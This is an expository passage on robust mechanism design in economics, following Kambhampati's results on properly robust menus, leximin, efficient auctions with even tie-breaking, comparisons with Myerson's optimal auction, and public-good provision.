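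A menu is properly robust if it is optimal for some list that covers every type and is strongly adversarial with respect to that menu. Such a list starts with the least profitable types, so every properly robust menu is also perfectly robust.

The order of the beliefs depends on the menu's profits, and the best menu depends on the order of the beliefs. A properly robust menu must therefore be the best choice for an order that is consistent with its own profits. In the three-type example, the first belief must be certainty that the buyer is type 1, as for every robust menu, and this fixes type 1's offer. That leaves three cases to check: the seller can introduce type 2 before type 3, type 3 before type 2, or both in the same belief.

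| Beliefs after type 1 | Best qualities | Profits from types 1, 2, 3 | Do the profits justify the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2, then type 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | Yes |
| Type 3, then type 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | No, because type 2 earns her less and should come first |
| Types 2 and 3 together, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 | 1, 1.5, 3 | 0.5, 0.875, 2 | No, because types 2 and 3 earn her different amounts |

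Changing the probabilities in the last row doesn't help. Whatever they are, the best menu earns at most 1 from type 2 and at least 1.5 from type 3, so the two profits are never equal.

A seller can't justify the order 1, 3, 2 by choosing a menu that makes type 3 less profitable than type 2. For example, if the seller offers qualities of 1, 2 and 4.2 at prices of 1, 3 and 9.6, it earns 1 from type 2 and only 0.78 from type 3. This makes the list strongly adversarial, but the menu isn't optimal for the list, because the seller could earn more from type 3 by cutting the top quality to 3.

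### Costly mistakes and cheap ones

The name "proper" comes from proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978 as a stricter version of Selten's perfect equilibrium. In Selten's version, players allow for mistakes by their opponents, but any mistake can be more likely than any other. Myerson adds that if one action is worse for a player than another, the probability of the worse one can be at most a tiny fraction of the other's, and this fraction shrinks to zero.

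Blume and colleagues show the difference with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. The game is symmetric, so one table gives either player's payoff from their own action (row) against the other player's (column).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If both players choose B, neither gains by switching, because C also yields a payoff of 2 against B. B yields 1 more than C if the opponent plays A by mistake, and 1 less if the opponent plays C by mistake. A player who thinks A is the more likely mistake will therefore stay with B, so both players choosing B is a perfect equilibrium.

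It is not a proper equilibrium, because an opponent who plays A by mistake loses 1, while one who plays C by mistake loses nothing. Each player should therefore expect C to be the more common mistake and play C. Both players choosing C is the only proper equilibrium.

In the seller's game against Nature, Nature's best reply to the efficient menu is to send type 1. Sending type 2 instead lowers Nature's payoff by 0.5, and sending type 3 lowers it by 1. Ranking Nature's mistakes by how much they lower its payoff is therefore the same as ranking buyer types by the seller's profit. Blume and colleagues say that beliefs "respect preferences" when they rank an opponent's actions by the opponent's payoffs, and they prove that a pair of strategies is a proper equilibrium exactly when some full-support beliefs with this property support it. In a zero-sum game, this property is the strongly adversarial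 condition. As with perfect robustness, Kambhampati drops the corresponding requirement on Nature's own strategy.

A similar idea appears in Melvin Dresher's 1961 book on games of strategy. Kambhampati describes Dresher's advice for zero-sum games as maximising a player's guaranteed gain when a strategic opponent makes a mistake. Eric van Damme observed in 1983 that this procedure finds proper equilibrium strategies.

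The seller can follow the same advice by starting with the menus that guarantee 0.5 and considering only types 2 and 3. The most she can guarantee from these types is 1, because no robust menu earns more than 1 from type 2. To guarantee 1, she must sell quality 2 to type 2 at a price of 3, but type 3's quality can still be anything from 2 to 4. She then maximises her profit from type 3 by choosing quality 3.

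The comparison with games explains which beliefs the condition allows, but it doesn't give the seller a reason to hold them. Opponents in a game are less likely to make mistakes that hurt them more, because they try harder to avoid them. Buyers are not trying to hurt the seller, so she has no reason to expect fewer of the types she would most like to meet. "Infinitely more likely" therefore has to describe how much priority she gives a type, not how often she expects to meet it.

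### Leximin

The leximin criterion gives the same ranking without any beliefs. The seller lists each mechanism's profits from lowest to highest, then compares the lowest profits, the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. The efficient menu has profits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 has profits of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so it loses on the second comparison.

Kambhampati traces the criterion to theories of social choice and justice, citing Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). There, it ranks social arrangements by the well-being of their members. The better arrangement is the one whose worst-off member does better. If the worst-off member does equally well under both, the comparison moves to the second worst-off. The seller's version replaces people with buyer types and well-being with profit.

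In decision theory, leximin is a way to repair maxmin. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, call maxmin a rather weak rule because it ignores everything about an option except its lowest payoff. They compare leximin with another repair, the protective criterion, which ignores the states in which two options pay the same and compares their lowest payoffs in the remaining states.

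Suppose one option pays 30, 60, 10 and 50 in four states, and another pays 30, 40, 10 and 70. Both have a minimum of 10. They differ only in the second and fourth states, where the first option pays at least 50 and the second might pay only 40, so the protective criterion picks the first, as does leximin. If the second option instead pays 30, 10, 70 and 10, the protective criterion favors neither, because each has a minimum of 10 across the states where they differ. Leximin still picks the first option, because it pays 10 in only one state and the second pays 10 in two.

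A 2024 working paper by Andrew Mackenzie justifies leximin by attitudes to risk. According to Kambhampati, Mackenzie's decision maker has a single probability distribution and an ordered list of utility functions, and leximin follows from an axiom of maximal risk aversion. In the three-type example with equally likely types, the efficient menu earns the lowest profit, 0.5, with probability one third, while the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 earns it with probability two thirds. A seller who is as averse to risk as possible minimises the chance of the lowest profit, whatever she might gain otherwise, so she chooses the efficient menu. Mackenzie calls this model in a sense the "dual" of the one used for proper robustness, which has one utility function and a list of probabilities.

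### How proper robustness leads to leximin

Kambhampati proves in Proposition 4 that every properly robust mechanism is leximin optimal, and that the converse holds if the seller chooses from finitely many mechanisms and lotteries over them.

To see why proper robustness implies leximin optimality, let m be a properly robust mechanism and m′ any other mechanism. Group the types by the profit they yield under m. The seller's list includes every type in the least profitable group before any other type. If m′ earned at least as much as m from every type in this group, and more from one of them, the seller would prefer m′ under this list, and m would not be optimal. So m′ must either earn less than m from some type in the group or earn the same from all of them. In the first case, m′ has a lower minimum and ranks below m under leximin. In the second, the same comparison applies to the next group.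 Repeating this comparison, we find that m′ either ranks below m at some group or ties with m at every type.

For the converse, Kambhampati starts with a leximin-optimal mechanism m and looks for a belief that covers exactly the k least profitable groups and makes m optimal. Suppose no such belief exists. By the theorem of Blackwell and Girshick, which links undominated choices to beliefs, some m′ then earns at least as much as m from every type in those groups and more from one. m′ may earn much less than m from the other types, but the seller can choose m′ with a very small probability and m otherwise, so that the other types still yield more than those in the k groups did under m. This lottery raises one of the low profits and lowers none of them, so it beats m under leximin, a contradiction. The beliefs therefore exist for k = 1, 2 and so on, and together they form the required list.

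This proof needs lotteries, as an example in the 2025 version shows.

| State | U | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 6 | 4 |

If the decision maker must choose a single option, leximin picks D, whose sorted payoffs are 3, 4 and 4. But Kambhampati shows that D is not optimal for any list of beliefs that covers every state. The average payoff of U and M is 4.5 in both L and R, so at least one of them beats D under the first belief that includes either state. If the decision maker can toss a coin to choose between U and M, this lottery is both leximin optimal and properly robust. The seller does not have this problem, because she can always replace a lottery over menus with a single menu that earns the same revenue from each type as the lottery does.

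### Why only the efficient menu is properly robust

The converse in Proposition 4 doesn't apply to a seller with infinitely many menus. The beliefs in its proof cannot exist for the efficient menu, because no belief that gives both type 1 and type 2 positive probability makes that menu optimal. To prove that the efficient and maximal menu is the only properly robust one (Proposition 7), Kambhampati instead lists the types one at a time, from lowest to highest.

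This list is strongly adversarial because the seller's profit under the efficient menu never falls as the buyer's type rises. In the example, raising quality from 1 to 2 is worth 2 to type 2 and costs the seller 1.5, so she earns 0.5 more from type 2 than from type 1. She also earns 0.5 more from type 3 than from type 2.

It remains to show that the efficient menu is the best choice for the list:

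1. The seller first assumes that the buyer is type 1. Her only best offer is quality 1 at a price of 1, as in every robust menu.
2. Next, she assumes that the buyer is type 2. With type 1's offer fixed, her only best offer is quality 2 at a price of 3, as in the two-type case. Her profit is 1.
3. Finally, she assumes that the buyer is type 3. This buyer could take quality 2, worth 6 to them, at a price of 3, so the rent is at least 3. Her profit is at most 3q − q²/2 − 3. Since the rent doesn't depend on q, she maximises the surplus and offers quality 3. The price is 6 and her profit is 1.5.

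Each step has only one solution, and the resulting menu satisfies every incentive and participation constraint. The same steps work for any number of types. They also rule out lotteries over qualities, because each type has a unique efficient quality.

The order of the steps removes the distortion. A Bayesian seller lowers type 2's quality to reduce type 3's rent. Under proper robustness, the seller settles type 2's offer before she gives any weight to type 3. When she reaches type 3, that type's rent is already fixed, so she can only maximize her profit given that rent.

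Kambhampati uses averaging to show that no other menu is properly robust, even one supported by a different list. By Proposition 4, two properly robust menus would both be leximin optimal, so they would have the same profits when sorted from lowest to highest. If they earned these profits from different types, their average would be better under leximin than either. For example, if one earned 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from types 1, 2 and 3, and the other earned 0.5, 1.5 and 1, the average would earn 0.5, 1.25 and 1.25. In general, averaging raises the lowest of the profits on which two such menus disagree, without lowering any other profit below that level. So the two menus must earn the same from every type. The second menu is then also optimal for the list that starts with type 1 and goes up, and since that list has only one optimal menu, the two are the same.

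The efficient menu beats any other menu under the protective criterion as well as under leximin. By the steps above, the other menu earns less than the efficient menu from the lowest type to which the two make different offers. The efficient menu earns at least as much from every higher type as it does from this one. Therefore, among the types on which the menus differ, the efficient menu has the higher minimum.

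Pavan restates the result for a buyer who procures output from a supplier with private costs. The worst case is the supplier with the highest cost, so the list runs from highest cost to lowest. The buyer purchases the efficient quantity from every supplier, at the lowest payments that the suppliers' incentives allow.

### Does caution about the worst case extend to the second worst?

Maxmin does not imply proper robustness, so the case for the efficient menu depends on whether a cautious seller has a reason to go beyond maxmin. The best reason is that after she has fixed type 1's offer, she faces a smaller version of the original problem, because she still doesn't know whether type 2 or type 3 is more common. If not knowing the distribution over all three types was a reason to maximise her lowest profit, then not knowing the distribution over types 2 and 3 seems to be a reason to do the same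 for those two. A seller who prefers qualities 1, 1 and 3 needs to explain why she is confident that type 3 matters more.

Leximin also avoids the main objection to regret. As Kambhampati notes, the ranking of two menus under proper robustness doesn't depend on which other options are available.

However, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin don't support leximin, because they include continuity, which leximin violates. If the seller charges one cent less for everything on the efficient menu, her profits fall to 0.49, 0.99 and 1.49, and leximin now ranks it below the menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3, which earns 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The one-cent price cut reverses the ranking even though the efficient menu still earns 0.49 more from type 2. Blume and colleagues report the view that theorists may have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour.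 This weakens the objection, but a seller who chose maxmin because of its axioms would still need different axioms to justify leximin.

A more practical objection is that leximin ignores how much profit the seller gives up. If she started from the efficient menu and cut type 2's quality from 2 to 1.9, she would lose 0.005 on each type 2 buyer and gain 0.1 on each type 3 buyer, which is 20 times as much. If she cut it to 1.99, the gain would be 200 times the loss. Leximin rejects both changes. It also rejects changes with much larger gains. If the highest type is 10 instead of 3, lowering type 2's quality from 2 to 1 costs the seller 0.5 on type 2 and raises her profit from the highest type from 33 to 41.

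Defenders of leximin can reply that maxmin also ignores the sizes of gains and losses. A maxmin seller refuses to cut type 1's quality even when the gains from types 2 and 3 are much larger than the loss. Anyone who objects to leximin on these grounds should arguably object to maxmin too.

But the first step guarantees the seller at least 0.5 whatever the distribution, and she can promise that amount to a lender. Choosing the efficient menu over the one with qualities 1, 1 and 3 does not increase this guarantee. It only raises what she can promise if the buyer is not type 1, which is of little use to a lender who wants to know the minimum. The argument for going beyond the first step is therefore stronger for a seller who is cautious by temperament than for one who needs a guarantee.

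The analogy with Rawls and Sen doesn't help much either. The second worst-off person in a society is a real person who may object to being made poorer so that someone else can be richer, but buyer types have no such claim on the seller's profit. When the seller accepts less from type 2 to earn more from type 3, she is only moving money between her own possible outcomes.

Criteria that count forgone profits lead to other menus, even among those that guarantee a profit of 0.5. A seller who could see the buyer's type would earn 0.5 from type 1, 2 from type 2 and 4.5 from type 3. The next table compares this benchmark with three perfectly robust menus, all of which sell quality 1 to type 1 and quality 3 to type 3.

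| Quality for type 2 | Profits from types 1, 2, 3 | Largest regret | Lowest share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.5, 0.875, 2 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3 | 0.33 |

Leximin picks the efficient menu in the last row. Minimising the largest regret picks the first row, because the largest regret always comes from type 3. Maximising the lowest share picks a quality of about 1.5 for type 2, which balances the shares from types 2 and 3.

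The contrast is sharper when the rule does not have to keep the highest guarantee. Pavan presents a result of Bergemann and colleagues on procurement, in which the buyer wants to secure the largest possible share of the efficient surplus. If output q is worth 2√q to the buyer and each supplier has a constant unit cost, the best rule is to pay the supplier half of that value. The buyer then purchases a quarter of the efficient quantity from every supplier and keeps half of the efficient surplus, whatever the unit cost.

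## What do the criteria select in an auction with several bidders?

Suppose the seller has one object and two or more bidders, each with a value from the same list θ₁ < θ₂ < … < θₙ. A type profile lists every bidder's value. The seller is uncertain about the profile and considers every distribution over profiles possible, including those in which the bidders' values are correlated. She already owns the object, so her profit is her revenue. The running example now has two bidders with values 1, 2 or 3, which gives nine profiles. In the profile (2, 1), the first bidder has value 2 and the second has value 1.

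Kambhampati considers only dominant-strategy auctions in which no honest bidder ever loses by taking part.

If the other bidders' reports are held fixed, each bidder faces something like the one-buyer menu, with a probability of winning in place of quality. This probability can't fall as the bidder's report rises, and the highest payments have a familiar form:

Pⁱ(θ₁) = Qⁱ(θ₁) × θ₁,

Pⁱ(θₖ) = Pⁱ(θₖ₋₁) + [Qⁱ(θₖ) − Qⁱ(θₖ₋₁)] × θₖ for each higher type θₖ.

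For each increase in the probability of winning, a bidder pays what that increase is worth to the lowest type that gets it. For example, suppose the seller tosses a coin when both bidders report 1, and otherwise sells to the higher bidder. Against a rival who reports 1, bidder 1 wins with probability 0.5 by reporting 1 and with certainty by reporting 2. If bidder 1's value is 2, he pays 0.5 for the first 0.5 of probability, which is priced at value 1, and 1 for the remaining 0.5, which is priced at value 2, or 1.5 in total.

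An auction is efficient and maximal if it always gives the object to a bidder with the highest value and charges these payments. There are many such auctions because the seller can break ties in any way.

The payments need a separate condition because the list of types is finite. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) proved that when values are spread over an interval, the seller's revenue depends only on who wins in each case and on what the lowest types gain. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (2018) notes that with discrete types, the allocation rule does not always determine the payments in an incentive-compatible mechanism. In the example, the seller could charge the bidder with value 2 anything from 1 to 1.5 without giving any type a reason to misreport.

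### Robust auctions

An auction is robust if and only if it sells the object for θ₁ when every bidder has the lowest value, θ₁, and never earns less at any other profile of values (Kambhampati, Proposition 8). The seller can guarantee θ₁ by always selling to bidder 1 at that price. No auction guarantees more, because nobody pays more than θ₁ for the object when all bidders value it at θ₁.

With one buyer, the only robust mechanism was a price equal to the lowest value, because the seller had nothing better to offer higher types. With two bidders, neither has to win for certain at (1, 1), so the seller can charge a bidder with a higher value for a better chance of winning.

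Kambhampati describes a robust auction with two types that forgoes revenue when a bidder has the high value. Suppose the values are 1 and 2. At (1, 1) each bidder wins with probability 1/2. If only one bidder has value 2, that bidder wins with probability 3/4, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. If both have value 2, each wins with probability 1/4. This auction earns 1 at every profile. The efficient and maximal auction that breaks ties evenly also earns 1 at (1, 1), but it earns 1.5 when only one bidder has value 2 and 2 when both do, so it dominates the first auction.

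### What perfect robustness still allows

A perfectly robust auction charges the highest payments that its allocation rule allows, and it is efficient at every profile in which the highest value is θ₁ or θₙ (Proposition 9). The condition on θ₁ comes from robustness.

To see why the condition on θₙ is needed, suppose bidder 1 has value 3 and bidder 2 has value 2, but bidder 2 sometimes wins. The seller could give bidder 1 the object for certain whenever bidder 1 reports 3. She collects 3 for each unit of probability she adds and loses at most 2 for each unit she takes from bidder 2. Nobody has a value above 3, so the change doesn't increase anyone else's rent. Her revenue rises at this profile and doesn't fall at any other, so the original auction is dominated. The same change also raises revenue if she was sometimes keeping the object.

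With only two types, every profile has θ₁ or θₙ as its highest value, so the perfectly robust auctions are exactly the efficient and maximal ones. Kambhampati supports them with a list of three beliefs. In the first, all bidders have the low value; in the second, all mixed profiles are equally likely; and in the third, all bidders have the high value. The equal probabilities in the second belief make the seller indifferent to how ties are broken. With two bidders, raising bidder 1's chance of winning the tie at (1, 1) lowers the seller's revenue at (2, 1) and raises it by the same amount at (1, 2).

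With three types, a perfectly robust auction can be inefficient because the seller keeps the object or because she gives it to the lower bidder. The table compares the revenue from Kambhampati's example of each case with the revenue from the efficient and maximal auction that breaks ties evenly.

| Values of bidders 1 and 2 | Efficient, even ties | Sometimes keeps the object at (2, 2) | Sells to bidder 2 at (2, 1) |
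|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the middle auction, each bidder wins with probability 1/4 at (2, 2), so the seller keeps the object half the time and loses 1. But a bidder with value 3 now has less to gain by reporting 2 against a rival with value 2, so the seller earns 0.25 more at (3, 2) and at (2, 3).

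The supporting list starts with (1, 1). Its second belief gives (2, 2) probability 0.2 and (3, 2) and (2, 3) probability 0.4 each. The expected loss from keeping the object at (2, 2), 0.2 × 1, then equals the expected gain, 0.8 × 0.25, so the seller is indifferent about how often she sells there. Later beliefs cover (1, 2) and (2, 1), then (1, 3) and (3, 1), and finally (3, 3), and lead her to sell efficiently at those profiles. She can't keep the object more than half the time at (2, 2), because she would earn less than 1 there and lose her guarantee.

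In the last auction, bidder 2 wins ties and also wins at (2, 1), despite the lower value. The supporting list puts (3, 1) directly after (1, 1). At (3, 1), the seller can charge bidder 1 the full 3 only if bidder 1 would have lost by reporting 1 or 2, so she gives bidder 1 no chance of winning at (1, 1) or (2, 1). The third belief, certainty of (3, 2), leads her to do the same when bidder 2 reports 2. Only the fourth belief, which makes (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 1) equally likely, gives any weight to (2, 1). By then she has ruled out selling to bidder 1 there, so she sells to bidder 2 for 1. The last belief covers the remaining profiles, (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3).

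Except at (3, 3), this auction works like offering the good to bidder 1 at a price of 3 and, if bidder 1 declines, to bidder 2 at a price of 1. It earns the minimum at six of the nine profiles. It is still undominated, because it earns 3 at (3, 1), where the efficient auction with even ties earns 1.5.

### Proper robustness and even ties

An auction is properly robust if and only if it is efficient, is maximal, and breaks ties evenly at every type profile in which no bidder has the highest type (Proposition 10). For two bidders and three types, Kambhampati uses a list of six beliefs, each of which assigns equal probability to the profiles in its support.

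| Belief | Profiles | Revenue with even ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1.5 |
| 3 | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 1.5 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| 5 | (3, 2) and (2, 3) | 2.5 |
| 6 | (3, 3) | 3 |

Revenue never falls along the list, so the list is strongly adversarial for this auction. Profile (3, 1) comes before (2, 2) because the seller earns less when one bidder is eager than when both are moderately eager.

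The seller reasons as in the one-buyer case. Under the first belief she must sell at (1, 1). Under the second, she earns the most by selling for certain to bidder 1 at (2, 1) and to bidder 2 at (1, 2). When she reaches (3, 1), bidder 1 can already win for certain by reporting 2, so he must also win for certain when his value is 3, at the same price. She would have liked to refuse bidder 1 at (2, 1) so that she could charge more at (3, 1), but (2, 1) comes first in the list. Under the remaining beliefs, she sells to the highest bidder at the remaining profiles.

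Every efficient and maximal auction is optimal for this list, whatever its rule for ties, but the list is not strongly adversarial for all of them.

Suppose the seller always favours bidder 1 at (1, 1). Bidder 1 with value 2 can then be sure of winning by reporting 1, so the seller earns only 1 at (2, 1), compared with 1.5 under an even split. She earns 2 at (1, 2), because bidder 2 cannot win by reporting 1. A strongly adversarial list for this auction must therefore put (2, 1) before (1, 2). But a seller who cares about (2, 1) first would favour bidder 2 at ties, which raises her revenue at (2, 1) to 2. That auction earns only 1 at (1, 2), so its list must put (1, 2) before (2, 1), and a seller with that priority would favour bidder 1. Only an even split is consistent with its own list.

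Leximin gives the same answer. If bidder 1 wins at (1, 1) with probability x, the seller earns 2 − x at (2, 1) and 1 + x at (1, 2). The smaller of these amounts is largest at x = 1/2. The seller earns the same amounts at (3, 1) and (1, 3), so always choosing bidder 1 at (1, 1) gives revenue 1 at three profiles, compared with one profile when x = 1/2.

At (3, 3) the tie-breaking rule doesn't matter. The seller collects 3 whoever wins, and no type is higher than 3, so a bidder's chance of winning there can't limit what she charges a higher type.

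Kambhampati rules out other auctions with the averaging argument from the one-buyer case, which shows that any two properly robust auctions earn the same revenue at every profile. If a tied bidder below the top type had more than an equal share, the seller would earn less than that revenue at the profile where that bidder's value is one step higher.

Breaking ties evenly doesn't necessarily earn more on average. If the distribution of the bidders' values is symmetric, so that (2, 1) is as likely as (1, 2), all efficient and maximal auctions for two bidders have the same expected revenue. Even tie-breaking protects a seller who can't rule out that the bidder an uneven rule would favour usually has the higher value.

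### What the winner pays

Kambhampati shows that a sealed-bid auction or an ascending clock can implement the auction with even ties. A winner who ties for the highest bid pays that bid. Otherwise, if J bidders share the second-highest bid θₙ (here n is that bid's place on the list of possible values), the winner pays

[1/(J + 1)] × θₙ + [1 − 1/(J + 1)] × θₙ₊₁.

The winner pays a weighted average of θₙ and θₙ₊₁. By bidding θₙ, the winner would have tied with J others and won with probability 1/(J + 1), so this is the weight on θₙ. Bidding one step higher would have won for certain, so the remaining weight is on θₙ₊₁. With two bidders, the winner pays the midpoint of θₙ and θₙ₊₁, which is 1.5 when the values are 2 and 1. With three bidders and values of 2, 1 and 1, the winner pays 1.67.

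An ordinary second-price auction charges the winner only θₙ, and it is dominated when the list of values is finite. In the example, it earns 1 at (2, 1) and 2 at (3, 2). If the nine profiles are equally likely, it averages 1.56, compared with 1.89 for the properly robust auction. The difference shrinks with the spacing of the values. If they are a cent apart, the winner of the properly robust auction pays less than a cent above the second-highest bid. As the spacing approaches zero, the properly robust auction approaches a second-price auction with even ties and no reserve price.

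Admissibility alone does not rule out a reserve price, as Börgers and colleagues showed for fixed reserve prices. The worst-case criterion rules out a reserve above the lowest value, because the object would go unsold if every bidder had that value.

### Comparison with Myerson's auction

A Bayesian seller usually wants a reserve price. Myerson solved the seller's problem for independent values by giving each bidder a priority level, now known as the virtual value. For a finite list of types, the virtual value is

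θₖ − (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) × (probability of all higher types) / (probability of θₖ).

This is the virtual surplus from the quality problem, applied to a single object. If virtual values rise with true values, the seller sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keeps the object if none is positive. *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design* (2024) develops the theory for finite lists, partly because real bids come in steps such as cents.

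In Myerson's example, values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The virtual value of t is 2t − 100, so the seller sets a reserve price of 50. With two bidders, she keeps the object a quarter of the time. Myerson also shows that the best auction may favour a bidder with a lower value. If bidder A's value is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and bidder B's between 0 and 200, their virtual values are 2t − 100 and 2t − 200, so A wins with a value of 60 when B's value is 100. This discourages B from understating a high value. Selling to the lower bidder at (2, 1) in the perfectly robust auction serves a similar purpose.

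If the values 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, their virtual values are −1, 1 and 3, so the Bayesian seller refuses to sell at (1, 1). She loses 1 there, but a bidder with a higher value can no longer win by reporting 1. She therefore earns 2 instead of 1.5 at each of the four profiles in which one bidder has value 1 and the other has more. Her expected revenue is 18/9 = 2, about 6% more than the 17/9 ≈ 1.89 from the properly robust auction, but her auction guarantees her no revenue.

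The seller would gain more from a third bidder. With three independent bidders, the properly robust auction earns 2.33 on average. Bulow and Klemperer proved in 1996 that an extra bidder is generally worth more than the best reserve price if values are independent draws from the same "regular" distribution. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* uses this theorem to show that, under these conditions, a second-price auction with n bidders and no reserve earns at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of the best possible revenue.

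Without independence there is no such bound. If the two lowest possible values are 1 and 2, and one bidder always has the highest possible value while the other always has the lowest, the auction with even ties earns 1.5 however high the top value is. A seller who knew this pattern could collect the top value by offering the object to each bidder in turn at that price. The maxmin seller can't rule the pattern out, but she maximizes only her lowest revenue, not her share of what she could have earned.

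Myerson recommended that sellers make their best assessment of the probabilities and warned about "garbage-in, garbage-out". He also observed that bidders in his auction still have an incentive to bid honestly when the seller's prior is mistaken, because the payment rule depends only on who wins at each report. However, the seller may choose the wrong reserve price or favour the wrong bidder.

### Priors under which the efficient auction is best

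Kambhampati also shows which Bayesian sellers would choose the properly robust auction. The construction combines the six beliefs into one ordinary prior, which is a case of a general result about limits of priors. For example, the first belief can get 90% of the weight, the second 90% of what remains, and so on, with the last belief getting the rest. Because values are correlated under this prior, a bidder's virtual value also depends on the rival's type. It lies between 0.94 and 0.99 for a bidder with value 1, and between 1.78 and 1.95 for a bidder with value 2. If the share is 99% instead of 90%, these virtual values are above 0.99 and 1.97 respectively. As the share approaches 100%, virtual values converge to true values, so in the limit the seller gains nothing by keeping the object or selling it to the lower bidder.

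Under the 90% prior, the efficient auction is already exactly optimal among dominant-strategy auctions, because all the virtual values are positive and a higher true value always means a higher virtual value. With a single buyer, the efficient menu was never exactly optimal under such a prior, because small cuts in quality always raised the seller's profit. In the auction, the allocation changes only if the virtual values change sign or order.

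The same formula explains the auction in which the seller sometimes keeps the object at (2, 2). The second belief for that auction makes (3, 2) twice as likely as (2, 2), so a bidder with value 2 facing a rival with value 2 has a virtual value of 2 − 2 = 0, and the seller is indifferent between selling and keeping the object.

Correlation raises a difficulty for this Bayesian justification. In an example from Myerson, the seller and bidders share a correlated prior, and the seller collects the entire surplus by using side bets like those in Chung and Ely's two-bidder auction. A seller who actually held one of Kambhampati's correlated priors could use similar bets.

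However, some priors that fit the list make the bidders' values independent. Suppose each bidder's value is independently 1 with probability 0.989, 2 with probability 0.01 and 3 with probability 0.001. The six groups of profiles then have the same likelihood order as in the list, from (1, 1) down to (3, 3), and the virtual values are 0.99, 1.9 and 3. Side bets don't help when values are independent, so under this prior no auction of any kind has higher expected revenue than the properly robust one.

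## When does proper robustness select an inefficient rule?

In both the one-buyer problem and the auction, the seller earns more under the efficient rule when buyers have higher values. Kambhampati drops this feature in a third model, in which a firm sells a public good. A public good is one that everybody can use once it exists, such as a sea wall that protects a whole village. The only properly robust rule in this model is usually inefficient, and in a large group it rarely leads to production.

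### A good that everyone shares

A firm can produce a public good for I agents. Each agent has either a high value for it, θₕ, or a low value, θₗ, and only the agent knows which. The low value can be negative, so the model also covers a polluting plant that harms some of its neighbours. Production costs γ per head, or γI in total, with θₗ < γ < θₕ, so it is wasteful if everyone has the low value and worthwhile if everyone has the high value.

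For each combination of reports, a mechanism sets a probability of production and a payment from each agent. As in the auction, each agent must do best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and no honest agent may lose by taking part. The firm wants to maximise its profit, the sum of the payments minus the expected cost, and considers every distribution over type profiles possible.

Suppose there are five agents, each with a value of 1 or 0, and the cost per head is 0.5. The total cost is 2.5, so production is efficient when at least three agents have value 1. The surplus is 0.5 with three such agents, 1.5 with four and 2.5 with five.

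### Why the efficient rule loses money

As in the auction, the firm can charge a high-value agent the high value only for the increase in the probability of production that the agent's honest report causes. For the rest of the probability of production, it can charge only the low value.

When exactly three agents have the high value, the efficient rule is not to produce the good if any of them reports 0, so the firm can charge each of them 1. It collects 3, spends 2.5 and earns 0.5. When four or five agents have the high value, the firm would still produce the good if any one of them reported 0. None of them has a reason to pay, so the firm collects nothing and loses 2.5.

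In an auction, an extra bidder with a high value raises the price because the winner has to outbid that bidder. In the public good problem, an extra high-value agent makes the other agents' reports matter less, so the firm cannot charge them as much.

The highest profit the firm can guarantee is zero. It can earn zero by never producing, and it can't earn more when every agent has the low value, because the agents will not pay enough to cover the cost. A mechanism is therefore robust if and only if the firm does not lose money at any type profile (Proposition 11). The efficient rule meets this condition only if production is efficient solely when every agent has the high value. With five agents and values of 1 and 0, this requires a cost of at least 4.

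So the maxmin criterion already rules out the efficient rule in the example, and proper robustness can't bring it back.

### What perfect robustness leaves open

Never producing is robust, but producing only when all five agents report 1, and charging each of them 1, dominates it. The firm then earns 2.5 when all five report 1 and zero otherwise.

A perfectly robust rule charges the highest payments that its production probabilities allow, never produces when the total value is at or below the cost, and always produces when everyone has the high value (Proposition 12). If production is efficient only when everyone has the high value, only the efficient rule meets these conditions. Otherwise many rules can meet them, as an example with two agents shows.

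Let the values be 1 and 0 again, and let the total cost be 0.5, so that production is efficient if either agent has the high value. Suppose the firm produces with probability a when only agent 1 has the high value and with probability b when only agent 2 does. It earns 0.5a in the first case, 0.5b in the second, and 1.5 − a − b when both have the high value. Kambhampati shows that every choice of a and b with a + b ≤ 1.5 is perfectly robust. These choices include producing only when both agents have the high value (a = b = 0) and heavily favouring agent 1 (a = 1, b = 0.5).

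The same list of beliefs supports all of these rules. The first belief puts probability 1 on both agents having the low value. The second puts probability 0.4 on each profile with one high-value agent and 0.2 on the profile with two. Under the second belief, raising a by 0.1 earns an extra 0.05 with probability 0.4 and loses 0.1 with probability 0.2, so the firm is indifferent.

### Equalising profits

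Properly robust mechanisms are leximin optimal, so the firm maximizes its lowest profit, then its second lowest, and so on. With two agents, it earns zero when both have the low value, whatever it does. Its profit is 0.5a when only the first agent has the high value, 0.5b when only the second does, and 1.5 − a − b when both do. The smallest of these three profits is highest when they are all equal, at a = b = 0.6 and a profit of 0.3. Raising a or b would lower the profit when both agents have the high value, and lowering either would lower the profit when only that agent has it.

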